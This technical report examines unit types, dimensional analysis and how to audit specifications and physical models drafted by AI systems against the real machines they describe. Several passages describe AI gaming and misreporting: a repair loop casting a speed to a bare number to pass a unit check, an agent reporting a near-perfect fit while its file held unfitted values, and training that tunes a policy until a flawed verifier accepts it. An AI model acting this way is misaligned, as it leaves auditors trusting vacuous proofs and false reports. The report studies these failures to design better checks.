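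*AI Feynman* (2019) uses units earlier, to reduce the problem to fewer variables, all dimensionless. In the best case only a constant remains, as with the pendulum. According to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), the program recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the Feynman Lectures, a physics textbook, while an older program, Eureqa, recovered 71. But AI Feynman also looks for symmetries and for parts of a formula that it can solve separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much the units contributed.

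An experiment by Villar and colleagues isolates the effect better. They simulated a weight swinging on a spring and used regression to find the formula for its total energy. The regression's inputs form 187,500 products of powers up to a fixed level of complexity, but only 286 are dimensionless. The correct formula, divided by a reference energy, is a sum of five of these 286, including a constant. Using only the 286, the regression found the right coefficients to within the computer's rounding error. When they added 500 randomly chosen products that were not dimensionless, the regression no longer found the formula, and its mean squared error was ten times larger.

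### Networks whose outputs rescale

A function is unit-equivariant if changing the units of its inputs changes its outputs as their units require. Suppose a function calculates how long an object takes to fall and how much energy the fall releases from the height, the object's mass and the acceleration of gravity. If the unit of time becomes one fifth as long, the number for the acceleration falls to 1/25 of its value and the numbers for height and mass stay the same. The function's output for time must then become 5 times as large, and its output for energy 1/25 as large. *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) accepts a learned response as physically admissible only if it is unit-equivariant.

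Villar and colleagues built the condition into a neural network that predicts the motion of two weights hanging from springs, one below the other. The network receives only dimensionless numbers, and a final step multiplies its outputs by products of inputs that have the unit of energy. The total energy then determines how the weights move. They compared it with a network of the same size that received ordinary inputs. The errors below run from 0 (perfect) to 1:

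| Test data | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Every input that contains mass multiplied by a common factor of 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and spring lengths from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 2 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

The constraint did not help within the training ranges. Its benefit is clearest in the middle row, where every mass, spring constant and momentum is multiplied by 5. This is the same as measuring mass in a unit a fifth as large, so the weights follow the same paths as before, but the ordinary network's error rose by a factor of 67.

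This protects against a change of units only if the change applies to all the inputs. If the lengths arrive in feet while gravity stays in metres per second squared, the groups will have the wrong values, and the network will treat them as a different physical system. Villar and colleagues rely on the user to supply all inputs in one coherent system of units. The Mars Climate Orbiter's file would not have met this requirement, because one quantity was in the wrong unit.

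A general-purpose model can also learn the condition approximately. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) trains a model that answers physical questions about videos. Training multiplies the scale stated in the prompt and computes the target from the model's own answer at the original scale, so nobody has to label the videos. On new simulated videos, the median response slope, which should be 1, rose from 0.66 to 0.94. The error in rescaling fell from a factor of about 2 to about 1.5, so a proof still could not assume that the model meets the condition.

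### Moving a policy to a larger machine

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually on one machine or in one simulation. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) adapts trained policies to machines of other sizes without further training.

Their simplest policy balances a pendulum of mass m and length l by reading its angle and angular velocity ω and returning a torque τ. The dimensionless groups are the angle, ω√(l/g) and τ/(mgl). Suppose a policy for a 1 kg, 2 m pendulum is transferred to a 2 kg, 8 m pendulum. The method multiplies the new pendulum's angular velocity by √(8/2) = 2 before passing it to the policy, and multiplies the policy's torque by (2 × 8)/(1 × 2) = 8. The match is exact only if everything else scales too, including the motor's maximum torque, which must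 be 8 times as high.

They varied the mass, length and maximum torque of a simulated pendulum from a tenth to ten times the original values. They also tested a policy trained in simulation on a real pendulum, and experimented with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. When all the dimensionless groups matched, the scaled policies did as well as on the original machine. When some groups differed, the scaled policies generally did better than unscaled ones, but this was not guaranteed. For example, HalfCheetah's body length varied independently of its leg length, and scaling could not correct for the changed proportions.

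Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, trained both the policy and the world model on dimensionless variables. In simulation, their controllers balanced a pendulum and a pole on a cart over a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary controllers did. However, three of the groups printed in the paper are not dimensionless:

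| Quantity | Printed group | Unit that remains | Dimensionless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cart | speed/L | 1/s | speed/√(gL) |
| Angular velocity | ω√(g/L) | 1/s² | ω√(L/g) |
| Torque on the pendulum | τ/(Mg) | m | τ/(MgL) |

The paper's appendix has a correct group for the cart's speed but repeats the other two errors. If the program used the printed group for angular velocity, it would rescale that input in the wrong direction when the length changed. A dimension checker would have rejected all three incorrect groups.

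### Free constants and missing quantities

The formula T = l + m for a pendulum's period is nonsense because it adds a length to a mass. But T = c₁l + c₂m has consistent units if c₁ is in seconds per metre and c₂ in seconds per kilogram. A learner that may invent constants with any units can repair every formula this way. In mechanics it needs only three: a length, a time and a mass. It can divide each input by a suitable product of powers of these and apply any function to the resulting numbers. Restricting the learner to consistent formulas therefore excludes nothing unless someone fixes the list of constants in advance. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023) accordingly limits its method to problems where the units of all variables and constants are known.

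Closing the list has its own danger, which Villar and colleagues illustrate with the light from a hot body. The intensity depends on the wavelength λ and the temperature T, and physicists before 1900 would also have listed the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k. These inputs form no dimensionless group, so the only consistent law is

intensity = C·ckT/λ⁴

with an unknown number C. With C = 2 this is excellent at long wavelengths. For green light of 500 nanometres from a surface at 5,800 K, roughly the temperature of the Sun's, it is about 29 times too high. Max Planck solved the problem by adding a constant h with the unit of energy multiplied by time, which makes hc/(λkT) a dimensionless group. A learner with the old list could never have found his law, however much data it had.

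A missing quantity can also leave a dimensionless group that is valid but irrelevant. Suppose a data set lists the period, length and mass of several pendulums and the speed of sound in the room, but not g. The only group is the period times the speed of sound divided by the length, so the learner must make the period proportional to the length. If it fits the 1 m pendulum's period of 2 s, it predicts 8 s for a 4 m pendulum instead of 4 s. An unconstrained learner could have found from the data that the period is proportional to the square root of the length. Without the speed of sound, there would have been no group, and the user would have noticed that a quantity was missing.

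The best compromise is probably to allow new constants but have a person approve each one and state what it measures. The method of Yuan and Lozano-Durán could help show when one is needed, because it also estimates the lowest error any model could achieve with the given inputs. A high estimate may mean that a quantity is missing, although noisy measurements would raise it too.

Standardising data, a common form of normalisation, introduces free constants unnoticed. It replaces each input x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the input's mean in the training data and σ its standard deviation. Both have the same unit as x, so the result is dimensionless and any network can process it without breaking a unit rule. But μ and σ describe the training set, not the physics. Standardising also removes the information needed to form dimensionless groups. With a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m,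 for example, lengths of 1 m and 3 m become −1 and 1, which changes the ratio of the second to the first from 3 to −1. A team that wants both dimensionless groups and standardised inputs should form the groups first and then standardise them.

### What a specification can refer to

If a learned model is unit-equivariant, changing the units doesn't change whether its outputs satisfy a rule, provided the team converts all the inputs and the rule's limit. The same is true of Kennedy's typed programs. An equivariant model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always predicts half the true speed is equivariant.

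A proof about dimensionless groups can cover machines of many sizes, but a safety limit often doesn't grow with the machine. Suppose a policy swings a 2 m arm against gravity, and a verifier has proved that the tip never exceeds 0.25 m/s. An engineer then scales the policy to an 8 m arm by the method of Pascoa and colleagues. The angular velocity halves and the length quadruples, so the tip can now reach 0.5 m/s. The original proof is still correct about the group v/√(gl), but the limit is still 0.25 m/s because a person beside the larger arm is the same size as before. The team has to treat the limit as a separate quantity, which adds a dimensionless group, and prove the rule again for that group's new value.

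Learned models also have internal variables, the numbers a network computes between its inputs and outputs. The training data often can't determine the scale of these numbers. If the next layer multiplies an internal number z by a weight w, then in many networks one can double z and halve w without changing any output. A single internal number may also mix a position with a speed.

In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) assign "neural units" to such variables. A neural unit records how an internal array must change when the engineer rescales other parts of the network, and so which arrays the network can consistently add. In a billion-parameter language model, storing the main internal state as 8-bit integers increased the loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 0.009 with their design, compared with as much as 5.51 with conventional designs. But neural units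 exist even when the data have no physical units, and they don't connect z to metres or seconds.

A specification should therefore refer to outputs with declared physical units. If its author limits an internal variable, for example with z ≤ 0.5, retraining the network can change the rule's meaning even though its text stays the same.

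## Checking specifications and models written by AI

AI systems will probably draft many of the specifications and world models that Ammann expects people to audit. An auditor who receives hundreds of drafts needs a quick way to discard the bad ones, and a type checker is the easiest first filter to apply. It runs in seconds. It checks a draft without any information about what the author meant, so it can accept one that misstates its source text.

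### How many accepted drafts are faithful

In mathematics, the best data come from Lean. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation compiles if Lean accepts its syntax and types. The team accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models serving as judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning.

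An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read compiler errors, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that were graded faithful. Three people read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading, and the majority judged 54 of them wrong. The same reviewers read 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. Of these, 53 compiled (90%), and the majority judged 47 faithful (80%).

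One faulty translation concerned sets of matrices closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the translation, although the original statement was not about such sets. The translation was false, but it compiled, and one of the three reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

The newest models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% for each model. In two other reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would not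 be the case for a new machine's specification.

As drafts improve, a rejected draft is less likely to be bad. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of all drafts are bad, 79% of the rejected drafts are bad, but if only 1% are bad, that figure falls to 8%. An auditor who sees mostly false alarms might start to ignore rejections.

*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) translated 200 university physics problems into Lean using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a physicist checking the results. All 200 translations compile, but a language model judged that only 72% preserve the logic of the original problem. This percentage depends on which model is the judge. When GPT-5.1 worked alone, the same judge found that 76.5% of its translations preserve the logic, while a smaller model found that 28% do.

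In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements five times each, and checked the 450 formulas by hand. They found only two syntax errors, but about a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The success rate ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

Planning problems are often written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes the available actions, the starting state and the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 96% of generated PDDL is syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% has the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. The benchmark dates from 2024, so current AI models may do better. Finding a plan is weak evidence that the generated model has the right meaning, because the plan can work in that model and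 fail in the correct one. *SPAR* (2025), which generates planning models for drones, therefore runs plans from the generated model in a correct model, and plans from the correct model in the generated one.

**Physical models.** Modelica is a language for describing physical systems by their equations. *ModiGen* (Xiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested older AI models on writing 126 Modelica components. GPT-4o's components passed the syntax check in 95.6% of attempts, but only 27.4% ran in a simulator and 24.4% also behaved correctly. Components that matched the reference curves were also inspected by two people, who could reject them.

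In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave newer agents descriptions and noisy measurements of four simulated devices. Of 138 runs by nine language models, 133 produced a valid Modelica model built from permitted components, and 85 of those models matched the data.

There are fewer results to compare for SysML v2. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) notes that most evaluations emphasise grammar or the correctness of diagrams. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) describes earlier work that addressed syntax rather than meaning in the domain.

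| Task | System | Sample | Passed the formal check | Judged correct | Judge of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Lean | GPT-5.2 agent | 227 | 87% | 58% | Two language models |
| Mathematics in Lean | Aristotle | 59 | 90% | 80% | Three people |
| Mathematics in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 227 | 94% | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
| Mathematics in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 96% | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
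| Physics in Lean | Two language models and a physicist | 200 | 100% | 72% | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Temporal logic | Six language models | 450 | Over 99% | About 75% | People |
| Modelica components | GPT-4o | 126 | 96% | 24% | Simulation and two people |
| Modelica devices | Nine language models | 138 | 96% | 62% | Comparison with data |

### Can language models infer units?

There is little direct evidence on how well language models infer units in code or find unit errors in it. The closest evidence comes from exam-style questions. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark for condensed-matter physics, GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes and classed less than 2% of them as unit errors. That is encouraging, but physics questions usually state their units, while someone labeling existing code often has to infer them from names and context. Human developers did this correctly only about half the time.

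### Labels and formulas from the same author

A unit label is weaker evidence if it comes from the same AI system that wrote the formula. Suppose the system reads the number 250 in a data sheet, misses the column heading that gives the unit as mm/s, and writes the rule as v ≤ 250 m/s. The label and the formula agree, so the checker accepts the rule, which is as useless as the original one without a unit.

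Such labels can still catch slips, in which the author knew the right unit but forgot a conversion. Suppose 10 of 100 drafted rules have a unit error, of which six are slips and four are misunderstandings. The checker finds the six slips, leaving 94 rules, four of which are wrong. The share of correct rules rises from 90% to about 96%, but the labels are consistent with all four remaining errors.

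Frochte and Schmidt's comparison of each model file with its agent's report would similarly have missed a wrong assumption that the agent had put in both. It did expose a forgotten step in two of the 120 reports they could compare, where the report gave the fitted values but the file still contained the starting values. In one of these, the file's error was 750 times the measurement noise, although the report described an almost perfect fit.

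It is better to take labels from a source that the drafting model didn't write, such as a sensor's data sheet or the definition of a message format.

### What repair loops reward

Many systems return the checker's errors to the language model and let it try again. This improves the validity of drafts more than their meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 without tools produced translations that compiled for 54 statements, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of translations that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76.

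*LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in temporal logic. It combined examples, grammar constraints and symbolic checks to improve the formulas written by a small model, Mistral-7B. The share of valid formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues told their agent to check that its translation was faithful, but a run ended as soon as Lean accepted the code, whether or not the translation was faithful. When the agent had compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements probably take more steps, so this doesn't prove that the repairs themselves made the translations worse.

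A repair loop can easily get past a unit type checker without fixing the error. Suppose the checker rejects v ≤ 250 because v is a speed and 250 has no unit. The loop should look up the unit in the data sheet and add it to 250. But it is quicker to cast v to a bare number, which also passes the check and brings back the vacuous proof. A team can't simply ban casts, because they have legitimate uses, and *Lean4Physics* provides one for dimensions.

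The closest documented case concerns quantum mechanics rather than units. Over 75% of the quantum proofs that Meadows and colleagues produced replaced specialised objects with simpler ones. One proof replaced a quantum state, which is a vector, with a single complex number, so Lean verified little more than that a complex number times its conjugate equals its squared magnitude. An electrostatics proof was similarly reduced to x − 0 = x. Meadows and colleagues attribute the simplifications to Lean's lack of support for the notation, so these cases show what can happen when code has to compile and the right types are missing. They don't show an agent discarding types that were available.

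*SysTemp* (2025) repairs a SysML v2 model until it fits the grammar. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) also requires a planning problem to be solvable and to match its description, as judged by a language model. It compares the problem with a correct reference only in benchmarks, since real users don't have one.

Instructions to the AI may also help. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tells the agent to leave a proof unfinished and never weaken a statement to make the proof succeed. A repair loop could treat units similarly, stopping to ask a person whenever a repair adds a cast or removes a unit.

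### Comparing independent drafts

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, because a single adequate one is hard to write. They note that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two drafts that are each wrong 10% of the time would then both be wrong 1% of the time.

Language models' errors across drafts of the same requirement are not independent. The language models Newcomb and Ochoa tested were right about 75% of the time, so if their errors were independent, a model would get all five drafts of a requirement wrong in about 1 in 1,000 cases. This happened in 8 of the 90 combinations of model and requirement, and seven of those eight involved the same two requirements.

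One of these allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula required override to be permitted when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when either did. Only 5 of the 30 drafts were right, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong one.

Frochte and Schmidt found the same problem in physical models. In a task with a sled on a spring, eight runs with language models from four vendors got the mass wrong by almost the same amount, about 2.5%. The mismatch was in how the input force behaves between samples. All eight runs had joined the samples with straight lines, which turned each sudden step into a ramp.

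Disagreement between drafts is more useful than agreement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* proposes using a model checker to search for a behaviour that one draft allows and the other forbids. For the override rule, the checker could find a case in which one draft permits the override under a forbidden condition. A person can judge that case without reading either formula.

Sometimes both drafts are defensible because the text is ambiguous. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences, and 11 of its 14 formulas matched a valid reading. The main error was attaching a condition to the wrong time interval. If two drafts match different valid readings, the text's author has to decide which reading was intended.

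Drafts are more likely to have independent errors if their authors work from different material. For example, one author could derive a speed limit from the injury data behind it, while another copies it from the data sheet.

### An inserted-fault test

To measure its checks with planted errors, a team can take a specification and model that people have already reviewed and proceed as follows:

1. Run every check on the unmodified files and count the false alarms.
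2. Make copies with one fault each, for example 20 copies for each kind of fault.
3. Run each check on every copy, without telling human or AI reviewers which faults to expect.
4. Count the faults that each check catches, separately for each kind.

A single overall detection rate would be misleading because it depends on the mix of faults. A unit check that catches every missing conversion and nothing else scores 20% if a fifth of the faults are missing conversions, and 80% if four fifths are. Sample size also matters, because a check that catches all 20 faults of one kind in a small sample could still miss up to about 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence.

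The theory of unit types predicts most of the unit check's results in advance:

| Inserted fault | Example | Unit check | Another check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conversion | A speed in m/s compared with a limit in mm/s, both labelled | Catches it | Comparison of ranges |
| Wrong unit in the label | 250 m/s instead of 250 mm/s | Misses it | Comparison with the arm's range of 0 to 2 m/s |
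| Swapped arguments of one type | The speeds of the arm and a conveyor belt | Misses it | A test in which the two speeds differ |
| Flipped sign | A height limit with z pointing down | Misses it | Frame types, or a marker at a known position |
| Wrong constant | ¼mv² instead of ½mv² | Misses it | An energy balance |

None of the last three faults changes a type, so if a unit check catches one of them, the team should look for an accidental second fault in that copy.

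One agent in Frochte and Schmidt's study made this kind of error in a constant by itself. An electric motor has one constant that links its speed to the voltage it generates and its current to its torque. The agent fitted this constant as two separate numbers, 0.614 and 1.158. Both have the same dimension, so a unit check would have accepted them. The model also matched the measurements almost to the level of the noise. Only a power balance exposed the error, by showing that the model turned 32.9 kJ of electrical energy into 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy over 20 seconds.

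The test can also show whether two reviewers' errors are independent. If each misses 20 of 100 faults and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same faults. If they miss 15 of the same faults, the second reviewer adds little.

A team should also test the drafting model by changing the source text instead of the formal files. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) does this with numbers in mathematical proofs and checks whether the Lean version changes to match. For the robot arm, the team could change the limit in the data sheet from 250 to 230 mm/s. If the model still writes 250, it has probably supplied a familiar number instead of using the one in the text.

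## What agreement of types can and cannot establish

If someone swaps the speeds of two robot arms in a specification, a unit check misses it. More precise labels can prevent that swap, but any checker's result still depends only on the text of the specification and the model, which does not contain the things in the world that the symbols stand for.

### The exchange argument

Suppose two arms stand on opposite sides of a conveyor belt, and a sensor detects people near the left one. The safety engineer takes v₁ to be the left arm's speed and writes "whenever a person is near the left arm, v₁ ≤ 0.25 m/s". The modeller numbered the arms by network address, so v₁ in the model is the right arm's speed. Both sides of the interface contract describe v₁ as a gripper's speed relative to the factory floor, from 0 to 2 m/s.

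No check of these files can reveal which arm v₁ refers to:

1. The checker's input consists of formulas and labels.
2. The two speeds have the same type, so exchanging the arms they refer to changes no formula and no label.
3. A program that receives the same input returns the same verdict, so the check passes whether the two sides mean the same arm or different ones.

A pass is therefore no evidence at all about this swap, although it is still evidence against errors that would have changed a label.

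The proof isn't vacuous, because a controller that never slows the right arm would fail verification. The correct controller, which slows only the left arm when somebody is near it, would also fail. If engineers had designed that controller separately, the failure would lead them to discover the swap. But if a training program keeps adjusting a policy until the verifier accepts it, the resulting controller may slow the right arm whenever a person stands beside the left one.

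A symmetric rule avoids the problem. If both arms must slow whenever a person is near either one, it doesn't matter which arm v₁ refers to. However, an arm will sometimes slow unnecessarily.

A team can also find out which swaps would matter, by exchanging v₁ and v₂ in a copy of the specification and running the verifier again. If both versions pass, the controller satisfies the rule whichever arm v₁ refers to. If only the original passes, the certificate depends on the numbering, and somebody should go and look at the arms. With 12 shared variables in three types of four, there are 18 pairs to try. (Mix-ups among three or more variables need further runs.)

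### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam (1980) gives a more general version of this argument in *Models and Reality*. He considers an interpretation in which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, with compensating changes to every other word, so that the whole of science fits the evidence as well as before. Similarly, suppose "arm 1 is slower than arm 2" is true. If each name is reinterpreted to refer to the other arm, and "slower than" to mean "faster than", the sentence is still true. Even a complete list of true sentences therefore does not determine what its words refer to.

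One response is that causes determine reference, so v₁ refers to the speed of whichever arm produces the signal. Putnam answered that adding a causal theory of reference to one's description of the world is "just adding more theory", whose words can also be reinterpreted. Engineers do something similar when they add a sensor's serial number to a contract. The number is useful, but it is another label, and both files can cite sensor 4471 even when that sensor is bolted to the wrong arm.

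Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that nobody knows what "cat" means. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that he used this absurdity to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory could be false. He wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does."

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox*. He agreed that a theory cannot give all its words a meaning at once, but argued that people who already have a language that refers to things can add new terms to it a few at a time. Engineers can do this because they can already identify a sensor, a serial number and a loading door. They can explain v₁ in those words, and a colleague can check the explanation by looking at the equipment.

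The exchange argument also assumes much less than Putnam's. He had to reinterpret every word to keep all the sentences true, whereas the factory's mistake involves one symbol that has different meanings in two documents. A reader can reject his views on realism and still accept that a program's output depends only on its input.

### What a proof leaves out

In 1960, an American missile warning system mistook the rising Moon for an attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented this. He also asked whether people could sleep more easily if programs for launching missiles automatically were proven correct, and answered no. Designers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in the model's terms, and a proof about the program does not cover the relation between the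 model and the world.

Ladkin, in a critical discussion, calls this a drastic conclusion about verification. It is too drastic if it means that proofs are useless, since a proof can still rule out programming errors. The Moon example shows a faulty model rather than an interpretation mismatch, but Smith's point applies to both, because a proof takes the model and its connection to the world as given. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by egdaylight, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

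*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a sensor that switches on when a rising lift is 8.25 inches below a floor. The controller then turns off the motor, and the lift rises another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch below the floor. A proof assistant could confirm that subtraction, but someone would have to take a measurement to find out whether the sensor really switches on at 8.25 inches.

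### Designations

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on software requirements, proposed writing down how symbols relate to the world. According to Zave, they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood such issues better. They used designations, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* calls informal descriptions of what basic formal terms mean in the real world. Each designation pairs a term with a rule for recognising what the term refers to.

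Jackson's example is the formal term Mother(x, y). "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers count, and "natural mother" is unclear in cases of surrogacy. "Genetic mother" is good enough for most purposes. For the robot, "the arm nearer the loading door" is a better recognition rule than "the left arm", which depends on where the reader stands. "A person is near" needs a rule too, perhaps that some part of the person is inside the yellow line on the floor.

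Some everyday words are too unreliable to designate. Jackson's example is an airline's "flight", because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can use two planes. He therefore designates planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognise, and defines a trip as a take-off followed by the same plane's next landing.

A definition like this only builds new terms from old ones, so it adds no connection to the world. Jackson illustrates the difference with a warehouse, defining the expected stock as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals, and designating the actual stock as the number of items in the building. Both are counts of the same items, so a type checker would accept either in place of the other, but they differ once someone steals an item. A robot's commanded speed and actual speed also share a type but can differ.

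Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not whether the valve had closed. Both are yes-or-no values, so a type that recorded only that could not have distinguished them. Jackson thinks the faulty indication contributed to the accident and argues that the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy.

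Designations also change how people review a specification. Jackson warns that without them, readers guess what each term means and, when a statement seems false, revise the guess instead of challenging the statement. A reviewer who notices that the model's controller slows the right arm may conclude that v₁ must be the right arm. If v₁'s designation mentions the loading door, the reviewer has to report an error.

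No program can check a recognition rule, and every such rule has borderline cases. Jackson accepts this and says a claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the link between the claim's terms and the world. He therefore recommends designating as few terms as possible and choosing those that people can recognise most reliably. Designating few terms also keeps the document short enough for somebody to check every line.

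### Labels as evidence

The exchange argument concerns what a checker can establish from the files alone. But people write the labels, often after looking at the machine or its data sheet, so agreement between two labels can be good evidence about the world.

How strongly agreement supports a label depends on how accurate the labellers are and how independently they work. Suppose two people each label a variable correctly 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over four wrong labels. If they work independently, they agree on the right label in 81% of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.25%, so a label they agree on is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If the second person copies the first, the agreed label is wrong 10% of the time. If both are right only 51% of the time, like the developers who labelled unfamiliar robot code, an agreed label would be wrong about 19% of the time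 even if they worked independently.

Finer types help too, because they leave fewer swaps that the checker would accept. If a specification and its model share 12 untyped variables, there are 479,001,600 ways to match them one to one. Three types with four variables each leave 13,824 ways, and six types with two each leave 64. Lewis's answer to Putnam has a similar structure. As van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) describes it, Lewis divides classes of things into arbitrary and natural ones, which rules out bizarre interpretations. That division wouldn't help with the two arms, since the speed of one is as natural a quantity as the speed of the other.

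A team could give every variable its own type, such as "speed of the arm nearer the loading door", leaving only one way to match the specification's variables to the model's. The checker would then catch the swap if the variables were labelled correctly in both files. It would still miss the swap if somebody had copied a label from one file to the other without looking at the arms.

### The error that remains

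Suppose 10% of shared variables are mismatched, and a check catches 60% of the mismatches and raises no false alarms. (All these figures are invented.) Of 1,000 variables, 900 are correct and pass. Of the 100 mismatched ones, 40 also pass. The probability that a variable that passed is still wrong is

40 / (900 + 40) ≈ 4.3%

Suppose 10% of variables are mismatched, and a type check catches 60% of these without rejecting any correct variables. Of every 1,000 variables, 940 pass, and 40 of those (about 4.3%) are still wrong. But a proof usually depends on many variables. If it depends on 20 that pass, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − (900/940)²⁰, or about 58%, compared with 88% without the check. To bring it below 5%, the check would have to catch nearly 98% of the mismatches.

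These results depend on whether errors are correlated, and on which ones are. If a second check also catches 60% of mismatches and misses them independently of the first, the 58% falls to about 30%. If it misses exactly the same ones, the figure stays at 58%. Two unit checkers that read the same labels will miss nearly the same mismatches, so the figure will stay close to 58%.

Errors in different variables can also be correlated, for example because one engineer misread the same heading for all of them. In the extreme case, the 20 variables that passed are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that they are wrong is only 4.3%. With four groups of five variables that are right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error is about 16%. The expected number of wrong variables is 0.85 in every case.

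A spot check is more useful when errors in the variables' labels are correlated. If 20 labels are either all right or all wrong, measuring one variable on the real machine shows whether the other 19 labels are right, but if the errors are independent, somebody has to check all 20. A team that knows where each label came from can group the variables by author and source, and measure one from each group first.

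### Tests that involve the machine

In a replay, the team records one event on the real machine and passes the raw data through both the specification's definitions and the model's. Suppose a person, or a dummy that triggers the sensor, stands beside the left arm while it moves at 1.1 m/s and the right arm moves at 0.2 m/s. An observer notes which arm was fast. v₁ is 1.1 m/s by the specification's definitions and 0.2 m/s by the model's, which exposes the swap. The team should also compare the rule's result with the observer's judgment, because if both definitions used the right arm, the numbers would agree but the rule would accept an event in which a fast arm passed a person.

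Whether a mismatch shows depends on the event chosen. If both arms had moved at the same speed, the swap would have gone undetected. Similarly, a single reading of −40 degrees cannot distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit, because the two scales agree there. Two readings at different temperatures can, since two different straight lines meet at most once. Putnam made the more general point that observations fix what a word applies to only among the things observed. For example, a drone flight on a windless day does not show whether a variable is airspeed or ground speed.

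Replay also depends on the recorder. If somebody swapped the two sensor cables, the specification and the model receive the same wrong numbers and still agree. Only the observer's notes could then reveal the fault.

The team can test the model by predicting something with it and measuring the result with a separate instrument. If the model predicts that the gripper moves at 0.2 m/s, the gripper should take 5 seconds to cover a metre, which a tester can time with a stopwatch. This can reveal a wrong unit, a wrong constant or a badly labelled sensor in the model. It will not reveal small errors or a limit that is wrong only in the specification. The tester should choose the arm using the specification's designation. A tester who uses the model's numbering will time the arm that the model describes, find that the prediction is accurate and miss the swap.

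These tests can be run safely. A confusion between metres and millimetres is present at every speed, so a slow movement in an empty room exposes it as well as a fast one beside a person. Interpretation mismatches are therefore generally easier to test for than rare failures. Exceptions include mismatches involving wind, backward motion or leap seconds, which can be tested only when a suitable event occurs.

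Somebody also has to act on the result. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had Doppler-only solutions that disagreed with their other estimates, and nobody resolved the difference. Before the test, a team should decide how large an unexplained disagreement has to be to stop the project.

The rescaling test, based on Kennedy's scaling theorem, runs the proof in both metres and millimetres and compares the verdicts. It is easy to do because it needs no machine. But it is another check of the text, so it can detect a missing conversion, though it can't detect a swap.

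| Fault | Replay | Measurement | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 250 mm/s written as v ≤ 250 in a model in m/s | Caught, if the event broke the intended limit | Missed, because the model is right | Caught, if the 250 stays unchanged |
| v₁ is the left arm in the specification and the right arm in the model | Caught, if the speeds differ | Caught only if the tester follows the specification | Missed |
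| Sensor cables connected the wrong way round | Missed, unless an observer made notes | Caught, if the speeds differ | Missed |
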